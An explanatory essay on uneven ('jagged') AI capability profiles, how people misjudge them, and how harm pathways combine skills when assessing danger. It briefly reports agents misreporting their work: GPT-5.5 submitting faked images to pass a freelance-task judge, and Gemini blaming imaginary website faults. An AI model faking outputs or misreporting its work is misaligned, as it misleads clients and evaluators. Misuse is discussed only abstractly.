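# Jagged capability profiles and the difficulty of judging how dangerous an AI system is

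## What an uneven capability profile is

A capability profile describes how well one artificial intelligence (AI) system performs across many kinds of task, with a separate score for each kind. A school report that grades each subject is a profile in this sense, and averaging the grades into one number loses that detail. The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, operate a computer. Their profiles look strange to people because a model may outdo specialists at one task and then fail at another that most adults find easy. This makes it hard to judge how much harm a model could do, since nobody can test every task and evaluators have to infer the rest from the few they did test.

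A peak is a task or skill at which a system is far better than its average, and a gap is one at which it is far worse. The floor is the level the system reaches on all or nearly all the tasks in its profile. Jaggedness is how much a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern. A jagged system gets very different results on tasks that people find equally hard. A high peak alone does not show how high the floor is.

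### Benchmarks and agents

Most scores in a profile come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the results, so anyone can compare models with each other or with people. GPQA, for example, is a set of PhD-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Toner reports that the leading models of 2024 got about half of these questions right but struggled to say whether two lines in a simple picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would be able to do the line task within a year but wouldn't be able to answer the PhD questions for a very long time.

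Other scores come from watching agents. An AI agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser, and uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes the job or runs out of time or money. In a public experiment called AI Village, agents competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini model sold some, then complained in a blog post about technical faults, including a broken "publish" button on the web shop. All but one of the faults were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without realizing it.

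Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop for its staff. Claude chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, although nobody had built it to run a shop. But it sometimes invented the address where customers should send payments, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

These stories spread partly because they are entertaining, and they are anecdotes about particular models on particular days. But they do show that a system can be good at some parts of a job and bad at others, so "can it run a shop?" has no yes-or-no answer.

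### Where the idea comes from

The observation is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to a 2020 study of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Given only a few worked examples, GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

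The machines Moravec described in 1988 were good at calculation and bad at seeing. GPT-3, in 2020, was fluent in English but bad at arithmetic, which people had long trusted computers to do. Someone who had treated Moravec's observation as a list of what machines can and cannot do would have guessed wrong about GPT-3. A more modest version of the observation still holds. How hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and the tasks where the two differ can change.

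The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a study of management consultants who worked with and without AI. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem about equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made the adjective more widely known in 2024 with the phrase "jagged intelligence". Researchers have since coined other terms. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) use "ability inversion" for cases where a model looks strong on advanced tasks but is unreliable on basic operations that people perform consistently once they understand the rules.

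### Uneven compared with whom

People's abilities are uneven too, even across whole populations. Almost any adult can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but very few can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. This seems normal to us because we judge everything else against it. Morris and colleagues therefore define jaggedness by comparison with groups of people, and count a model as smooth if it is strong and weak at the same things as they are.

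A system's profile can be smooth at any level of ability. A system that was worse than people at every task by the same margin would have a perfectly smooth profile, and so would one that was better at every task by the same margin. Both would score zero on the jaggedness index, a single number that Morris and colleagues propose for measuring the spread. The profile also depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues consider a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts, and the choice can turn a peak into a gap. For example, a model that writes passable legal contracts is far ahead of the average adult but may be well behind a contract lawyer.

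Counting the letters in a word is easy for humans, but it isn't intrinsically easy, just as recalling the details of organic chemistry isn't intrinsically hard. When a model fails at counting letters, we learn that it differs from us, but not yet how much else it will fail at.

### The profile in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate. Mathematicians widely considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities,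 certified that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean and that the proof was correct. Several independent checking programs had accepted all 17 million lines.

Claude did not do this alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The project found a correct proof but did badly at the related task of making it readable, and hardly anyone can yet say why the proof is right. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

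The Riemann proof shows a high point in what Claude can do when an expert uses it. A profile needs scores for a single named model, and a launch announcement from earlier in the month includes some. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and with translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code in 30 hours. But Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard.

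The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can do paid freelance work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the details in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The index contains 240 projects, all real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modelling, architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief and the files needed for the job. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for nearly finished work such as a building plan.

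Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with AI judges. The AI judges ranked the agents roughly correctly, but their scores were badly wrong, and they rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at almost three times its true level. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object, which a judge would have noticed only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. The index's results also contradicted a popular rule of thumb that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it will be for an AI. The rule works reasonably well in programming, but 新智元 reports that it did not hold across the index's mix of trades.

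The scores have risen fast. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and the 41.3% followed four months later. An agent's score always depends on its tools and budget as well as the model, and some of the rise by July came from changes to these. The testers had added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for fixes. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

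The remaining 58.7% includes work that most adults could not do either, such as animating a video or drawing up an architect's plans. Fable 5.2's result on these projects may well be a strength compared with the general public. It looks like a weakness only when compared with professionals working in their own trades, or with the model's own record in mathematics. The results for office work are similar. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marks the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models it covered met the standard for an employee.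 The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's overall index of capabilities.

The famous silly mistakes come from an earlier period. In 2024, chatbots regularly miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and people still cite the example when arguing about what AI can do. Some recent papers also rely on older evidence, which can give the impression that nothing has changed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) catalogues many failures on tasks that are trivial for children, but the models it names are ones like GPT-4 and o1-mini, which are now several generations old. Fang and colleagues list counting among the operations on which models can be brittle, based on a 2024 study.

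But Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 consultant study and used Fable 5.2 at length before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (a hallucination is a confident statement that the model has made up). He still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people, but says they have become harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, not the result of a letter-counting test, and no doubt some model still miscounts the letters in "strawberry". But anyone who cites that mistake as evidence about the best models of late 2026 needs a recent example from one of them.

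Statements about what AI cannot do also go out of date when they concern very hard problems. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, three months before the proof arrived.

### Two opposite inferences about danger

Calling a model dangerous here means that it is able to cause severe harm or to enable a person to cause it. Whether the model is inclined to do harm and whether its developer has blocked certain uses are separate questions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards change what a user can get out of the model, but they do not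 change what the underlying model is able to do.

An AI system that fails easy tasks is not necessarily harmless, although that is one of two opposite conclusions that an uneven profile tempts people to draw. Such reasoning often works with people. A person who cannot tell whether two lines cross once or twice is unlikely to be much use in a chemistry laboratory. But the models of 2024 failed at the lines and still answered half of the PhD questions. An AI system's failure at a task suggests it is harmless only if the harm in question requires that task, and breaking into a computer network does not require counting the letters in "strawberry". Toner expects AI to stay jagged, but says that a jagged AI could still be disruptive and risky.

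The other mistake is to infer from a system's brilliant results that it can do anything dangerous. The Riemann proof made this inference especially tempting. Four days later, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asked whether the result was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The question is fair, because whatever produced one peak may have produced others that nobody has looked for, but a single peak does not establish the whole profile. Morris and colleagues warn that users may overestimate a model's floor because they have seen its spikes. A proof about prime numbers does not show whether the model that helped to find it could also grow a virus or keep a stolen password working.

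## Why impressions from everyday use mislead

Most people learn what an AI model can do by using one or hearing from someone who has. They see it succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and then guess how it would do on tasks they haven't tried. Someone who decides after a few months of office use that a model is harmless, or that it could do anything, is making this kind of guess. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tested how accurate such guesses are. Their experiments used ordinary material such as school maths, consulting work and parenting advice, but someone judging danger could easily make the mistakes they found.

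### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. The experiment took place in May and June 2023, although the final paper only came out in March 2026. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which admits about 1% of applicants. They were randomly assigned to three groups: one worked without AI, one could use GPT-4, and one could use GPT-4 and was trained with videos and documents on how to write instructions for it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

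About half of the consultants (385) got work that suited GPT-4. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its path from prototype to launch, in 18 steps that included listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Business students marked the answers out of ten and scored the AI users 32% higher on average. When design students with experience in footwear marked the answers again, the improvement was slightly larger, at about 36% for AI users without the training and 39% for those with it.

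The other 373 consultants got a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. They had to tell the head of an imaginary company which of its brands could grow the most, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The researchers and BCG started from the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews and looked for a version that consultants would do well but that nobody could solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. In the version they chose, the spreadsheet seems to contain everything needed, but a careful reader of the interviews finds details that change the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the interviews. The researchers tested both sets of tasks several times beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 was good at one and bad at the other.

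| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: clarity and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the brand task, the consultants with GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer than those without it. They were free to ignore GPT-4's advice, the work was of a familiar kind, and BCG gave them reasons to do it well. The top 20% earned a mention to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus. The training seems to have reduced accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weak evidence of this (p = 0.08).

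The wrong answers also read well. Graders who did not know which brand was correct found the recommendations written with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive. This was true even among recommendations for the wrong brand.

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail and used only that one, so the 19-point difference doesn't show how often such tasks come up in a consultant's week. They also measured the consultants' finished work, not their beliefs about GPT-4. Misplaced trust is the natural explanation for the result, but some consultants may have been saving effort, since the AI users finished sooner. The experiment also measured only the quality of business advice, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could help anyone make a weapon or attack a computer.

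### How people judge ability

People may misplace their trust because they judge AI systems the way they judge each other. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) sets out this idea in an "ability model", which gives each person a single level of ability in a subject and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability, while passing an easy task or failing a hard one is weaker evidence.

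Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a teacher has a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils get an easy problem right 98% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. Weak pupils get the easy problem right 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. If the new pupil solves the hard problem, the chance that the pupil is strong rises from 50% to 86%, while solving the easy one only raises it to 55%. Failing the hard problem lowers the chance to 31%, but failing the easy one lowers it to 9%.

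There is nothing wrong with the teacher's reasoning. Most modern standardised tests rely on statistical models with the same structure. But the reasoning needs to know how hard each problem is for whoever is attempting it. The teacher knows this for pupils and does not know it for an AI system, so she is likely to fall back on how hard the problem is for people. This is human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for an AI, and that what is easy for people is easy for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

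perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a person judges a task's difficulty by how hard it is for the AI, and at 1, only by how hard it is for humans. When λ is high, a silly mistake by the AI looks like a pupil failing an easy problem, and the person's opinion of the whole system drops sharply.

People also seem to assume that an AI has a single level of ability. This is doubtful for a jagged system, because its skill at one task may be a poor guide to its skill at another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and they still expected this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

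### Guessing ChatGPT's marks in maths

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks with a clear right answer and a known difficulty for humans. They gave adults recruited online 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international series of school maths tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

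ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right and the adults 67%. More surprisingly, ChatGPT failed about one in five problems whether people found them easy or hard, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

In the next experiment, 222 people guessed how a randomly chosen person had done on these problems, and 911 others guessed how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried ten problems and then estimated the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered correctly, and was paid a small amount for accuracy. Guesses about ChatGPT fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Its actual success rate was about 80% at every level of difficulty, so participants overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

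On average, people guessed that ChatGPT would score 80%, and it scored 82%. They judged its overall ability well but were wrong about which problems it would get right. Someone can therefore have an accurate general impression of a model and still make bad predictions about particular tasks.

Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and could revise a guess. As the ability model predicts, a success on a hard problem raised their confidence more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. The effect was about twice as strong for successes as for failures.

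This projection is understandable. Someone who knows nothing about ChatGPT has no better starting point than human difficulty, and the participants had just struggled through the hard problems themselves, which must have made them think about difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux treat projection as a fallback for people with little information, not as foolishness. It matters more whether people stop projecting once they have seen how the AI behaves.

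### Sixty chances to learn

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with a delegation game. The problems came in two colours. People got 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Each participant gave 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw whether each answer was correct. They then chose either a person or the AI to do a final batch of ten blue and ten green problems.

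The best choice was to give people the blue problems and the AI the green ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI does everything and 10.1 if people do. But someone who fully assumes that problems hard for people are also hard for the AI will never settle on this choice. If the AI beats people on the hard problems, this person concludes that it has more ability and must beat them on the easy ones too.

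The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants used "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. Others used a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

I would not lean too heavily on that improvement.

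This result comes from 117 people. In an earlier round with 309, removing the human features also made people less likely to give everything to the AI, but it did not lead more of them to the best choice. Many participants in that round seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later round. Even with the labels and 60 rounds of feedback, 45% of the Morgan group failed to find the best arrangement.

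### Strange mistakes and lost trust

The maths experiments took place in an artificial setting with small payments, so Dreyfuss and Raux also tested a real product. Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData, a website for parents and expectant parents. It matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so the answers are sound in themselves, but it sometimes picks the answer to a different question.

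Some of these mix-ups look more sensible than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a comparison of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake and would be unlikely to make the second. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents rated both answers as equally unhelpful but rated one mistake as much more understandable.

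Next, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two bad ones. Half saw understandable mistakes and half saw strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) used it. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is the better evidence.

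Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and a strange mix-up didn't mean the rest were bad. The parents who walked away reasoned much like someone who hears that a chatbot miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and concludes that it can't do anything serious.

### When a better model does worse

People's beliefs about a model also determine what they use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance, whereas people choose what to ask in everyday use. A model's success in everyday use therefore depends both on how many questions it can answer and on whether people ask it those questions.

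In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better, since it can do everything the first can and more. But a user may see that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic, use it only for that, and get a correct answer every time. The same user may see the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, assume it can do all of maths, and bring it single-variable problems too. If the questions are split evenly between the three topics, a third of the answers will be wrong. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because the stronger model has also solved problems that the weaker one couldn't.

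Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each time, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change it. They may take a correct answer in one science as a good sign for another, but they infer nothing about arithmetic from an answer about a television sitcom. So people usually generalise from one success only within what they regard as the same field, and they base the boundaries of these fields on their experience of human beings.

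Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people's expectations matched what each model could do. When wrongly expecting a success was no worse than wrongly expecting a failure, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrongly expecting a success was far worse, it came last, with 0.379. This is rather weak evidence for their claim that a more capable model can do worse in high-stakes use. The best model in the second comparison scored only 0.392, and the expectations came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the survey, not directly from people. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these figures do not establish that this happens often or by much.

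### Users who cannot see the weak spots

Projection is a mistake about where a system's weak spots are. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers users who don't make this mistake but don't know where the weak spots are. The paper is economic theory and has no experiment. Gans illustrates the idea with a bridge whose pylons are questions an AI can answer. The planks between the pylons sag more the longer they are.

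Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would wrongly judge the bridge safe if they relied on the engineer's average.

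In the full model, Gans scatters the pylons at random. A randomly chosen question then falls in a span that is on average twice as long as a typical one, and the expected squared error is also twice what a typical span would suggest. This error is 1/(3d), where d is the density of the pylons. Someone who can't see the pylons should use the AI only if they can tolerate an error of that size. But a user who can see them can rely on the AI in the short spans and avoid it in the long ones, which makes it worth having even when its average reliability is poor.

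Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why models can improve steadily on benchmarks and still surprise their users. His explanation assumes that new knowledge is distributed as randomly as the old, but developers may well aim their training at known weaknesses. He also assumes that users' questions are spread evenly over the whole range. If most everyday questions are common ones that the training data covers well, everyday use will make a model look more reliable than it is on unusual questions. Requests for help with growing a virus are presumably rare in everyday use, so most users have little experience of how a model handles them.

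### What has aged since 2023

The models in these experiments are old. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the maths scores come from GPT-3.5. Today's leading models would presumably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems, leaving no pattern of failures to predict. They might well get the brand task right too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can bring any given task within reach.

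More recent studies do not repeat these experiments with the best models of late 2026, but some suggest that how hard people find a question can be a reasonable guide to how well models will do on it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with openly available language models on everyday reasoning, including questions about where objects are in relation to each other. People averaged 71%, about the same as the best of these models, Gemma 4 31B, and people and models tended to go wrong on the same types of question. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models were better at predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence was a much worse guide to whether they were right.

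The complete lack of a connection between human difficulty and AI performance applied to one model and one set of maths problems. In other fields the connection exists, and projection gives roughly the right answer. But users can't easily tell which fields those are.

Users can't reliably learn what a model can do by asking it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had language models predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

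The findings about human judgement are likely to last longer, because they concern a habit older than ChatGPT. Other studies give them some support. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicting an AI's choices assumed that it would choose as they did, about as much as they assumed this of other people, but their predictions about the AI were less accurate. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers are prone to a similar mistake. When a model can define a concept such as metaphor, they expect it to recognise examples, as a person could, but models often fail. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, which fits the excessive confidence that Dreyfuss and Raux found on easy maths problems.

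ChatGPT was about a year old when Dreyfuss and Raux collected people's guesses, and those who have since used such systems every day may have learned to expect odd failures. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time because people's habits can change.

### Guessing at dangerous abilities

None of this evidence shows whether people currently overestimate or underestimate how dangerous AI is. The participants in the maths experiment erred in both directions and were nearly right on average, so their errors are not a reason to raise or lower every estimate of danger.

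The experiments suggest that casual observers misjudge a model when they assume it finds the same things hard as people do. They will tend to underrate it on steps that take people years of training and overrate it on steps any competent adult could manage. A strange blunder will lower their whole estimate too far, and a brilliant result will raise it too far, at least within what they regard as the same field. Specialists may make the same errors, and their forecasts of how AI would do in biology are a test of whether they do.

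Fluent writing can also mislead readers. Graders of the consultants' recommendations preferred the AI-assisted ones even when the advice was wrong. Similarly, a person with no laboratory training might be alarmed by a chatbot's confident instructions without being able to tell that they would not work. Someone qualified has to check the instructions before they count as evidence of danger.

For the users Vafa and colleagues had in mind, the serious mistake is to trust a model that then fails, as when a doctor relies on bad advice. For someone assessing danger, underestimating the model may be far worse than overestimating it. The scoring in their high-stakes comparison mostly penalised too much confidence in the model, so GPT-4's last place there does not mean that people overlook what capable models could do to harm them.

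Gans's distinction between users who can and cannot see the weak spots matters for misuse as well. A person trying to break into a computer can often find out within seconds whether a piece of code worked, and keep trying until one does. In a laboratory, a wrong instruction may go unnoticed for days, and by then it may have ruined the steps that came after it. An unreliable model could therefore help the intruder a lot but be of little use in the laboratory, even if its average reliability were the same for both tasks.

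## Which skills a harm requires: average, peak and weakest step

Whether an uneven profile makes a model more or less dangerous depends on the harm. Some harms require only one thing done extremely well, while others require a series of things done adequately. In a series, a single gap may prevent the harm. Assessors therefore have to work out what a harm requires before they can learn much about danger from a model's scores.

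A harm pathway is the list of steps that must all succeed for a particular harm to happen, with the skills each step needs. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws such pathways as flowcharts that lead from a property of an AI system to the eventual damage. Engineers have long used a similar method, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking the disaster down into smaller failures.

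That study used fault trees, which start with the disaster and work backwards through the events that could cause it. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough. If two independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, the condition for an AND gate is met 25% of the time and the condition for an OR gate 75% of the time.

### Same average, different dangers

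To see how much the gates matter, suppose 20 skills are relevant to causing harm, and we score a model on each in standard deviations above or below the average of some group of people. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

Morris and colleagues scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on a maths contest and a set of visual puzzles. Its average was 0.49 and the spread of its scores was 1.50. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, but as an illustration, we can round these figures to 0.5 and 1.5 and compare a model that has them with an imaginary smoother one that has the same average and a spread of only 0.5.

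If the 20 scores are independent and normally distributed around the model's average, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above it, and the lowest will be about the same distance below it.

| | Jagged model | Smoother model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected best of 20 skills | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Expected worst of 20 skills | −2.3 | −0.4 |

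About one person in 2,000 scores 3.3 or higher, and about one in 13 reaches the smoother model's best. If a single outstanding skill is enough for a harm, the jagged model is more dangerous. If the harm needs all 20 skills at a level not far below the human average, the smoother model is more dangerous, because the jagged one will probably fall short on at least one skill. If the harm consists of many small acts that draw equally on all 20 skills, the two models are about equally dangerous.

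Morris and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro an average of 1.38 and a spread of 0.91 on the same two tests. By the same calculation, its expected best is 3.1 and its expected worst is −0.3. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expected best has barely changed, but the expected worst has risen by two units. Morris and colleagues argue that complex attacks rarely rely on one narrow skill, so improvement in a model's weakest skills may be a sign that it is becoming able to carry out complicated plans.

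These results depend on the skills being independent. Skills that draw on the same knowledge may well rise and fall together. If the 20 skills were five groups of four, with identical scores within each group, there would be only five independent scores, so the jagged model's expected best would fall to 2.2 and its expected worst would rise to −1.2. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve, and a few very high peaks would make the best skill better than calculated here.

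The example also shows why it is risky to wait for a model's weaknesses to disappear. By the time the jagged model's expected worst skill reached the human average, its average skill would be 2.8 units above that level and its expected best skill 5.6 units above it. In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Coey notes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and therefore calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, even though judging by it can seem cautious.

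According to Coey, a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof that is easy to check. Its worst performance matters most when one failure can be catastrophic, as when a chatbot contributes to a user's psychosis. There the weakness itself causes the harm. A weakness can also make a strength more dangerous, as in Coey's example of a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging why someone is asking.

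### When every step must succeed

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because the cold made one kind of them, rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after these seals. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is about work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer treats a worker's skill as the chance of completing a task successfully, and multiplies these chances to get the expected value of the product. In his model, quantity can't make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

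The same multiplication works for a harm pathway. The numbers below are invented, and the steps do not stand for any real activity.

| | AI alone | Person alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Step 2 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Step 3 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Step 4 | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Step 5 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| All five steps | 14% | 0.5% | 62% |

The AI has an average success rate of 77% per step, but it completes the five-step pathway only 14% of the time. A system that succeeded 77% of the time at every step would complete it 27% of the time. Because the AI succeeds at step 4 only 20% of the time, it would complete the pathway only 20% of the time even if it became perfect at the other four steps.

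Mollick applies this reasoning to AI in *The Shape of AI* (2025), writing that a system "is only as functional as its worst components" and calling the weak points bottlenecks. In one project he describes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 large medical reviews in two days, which would have taken about 12 years of human work. But GPT-4.1 couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

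Mollick also points out that progress can be sudden when developers fix a bottleneck. In the table, raising the AI's success at step 4 from 20% to 90% would raise its overall success from 14% to 62%, even if it improved at nothing else. An assessor who had been reassured by the 14% figure would have little warning of this jump.

Multiplying the percentages is only correct if success at each step is independent of success at the others, which is doubtful for people. Suppose the "person alone" column shows what share of a large group could do each step. If the same people were good at everything, one in five of the group could complete the whole pathway without any AI, while multiplication gives only about one in 200. The AI would then make much less difference to the group than the table implies. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as a remedy. These let the chance of success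 at one step depend on the results of earlier steps, but experts find it hard to supply reliable numbers for them.

### People who fill the gaps

The last column of the table, including the 62%, uses a calculation from *On Jaggedness* that gives each task to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it. The person in the example has almost no chance of succeeding alone and is worse than the AI at four of the five steps. But because the person is good at the one step where the AI is bad, the pair is more than four times as likely to succeed as the AI alone.

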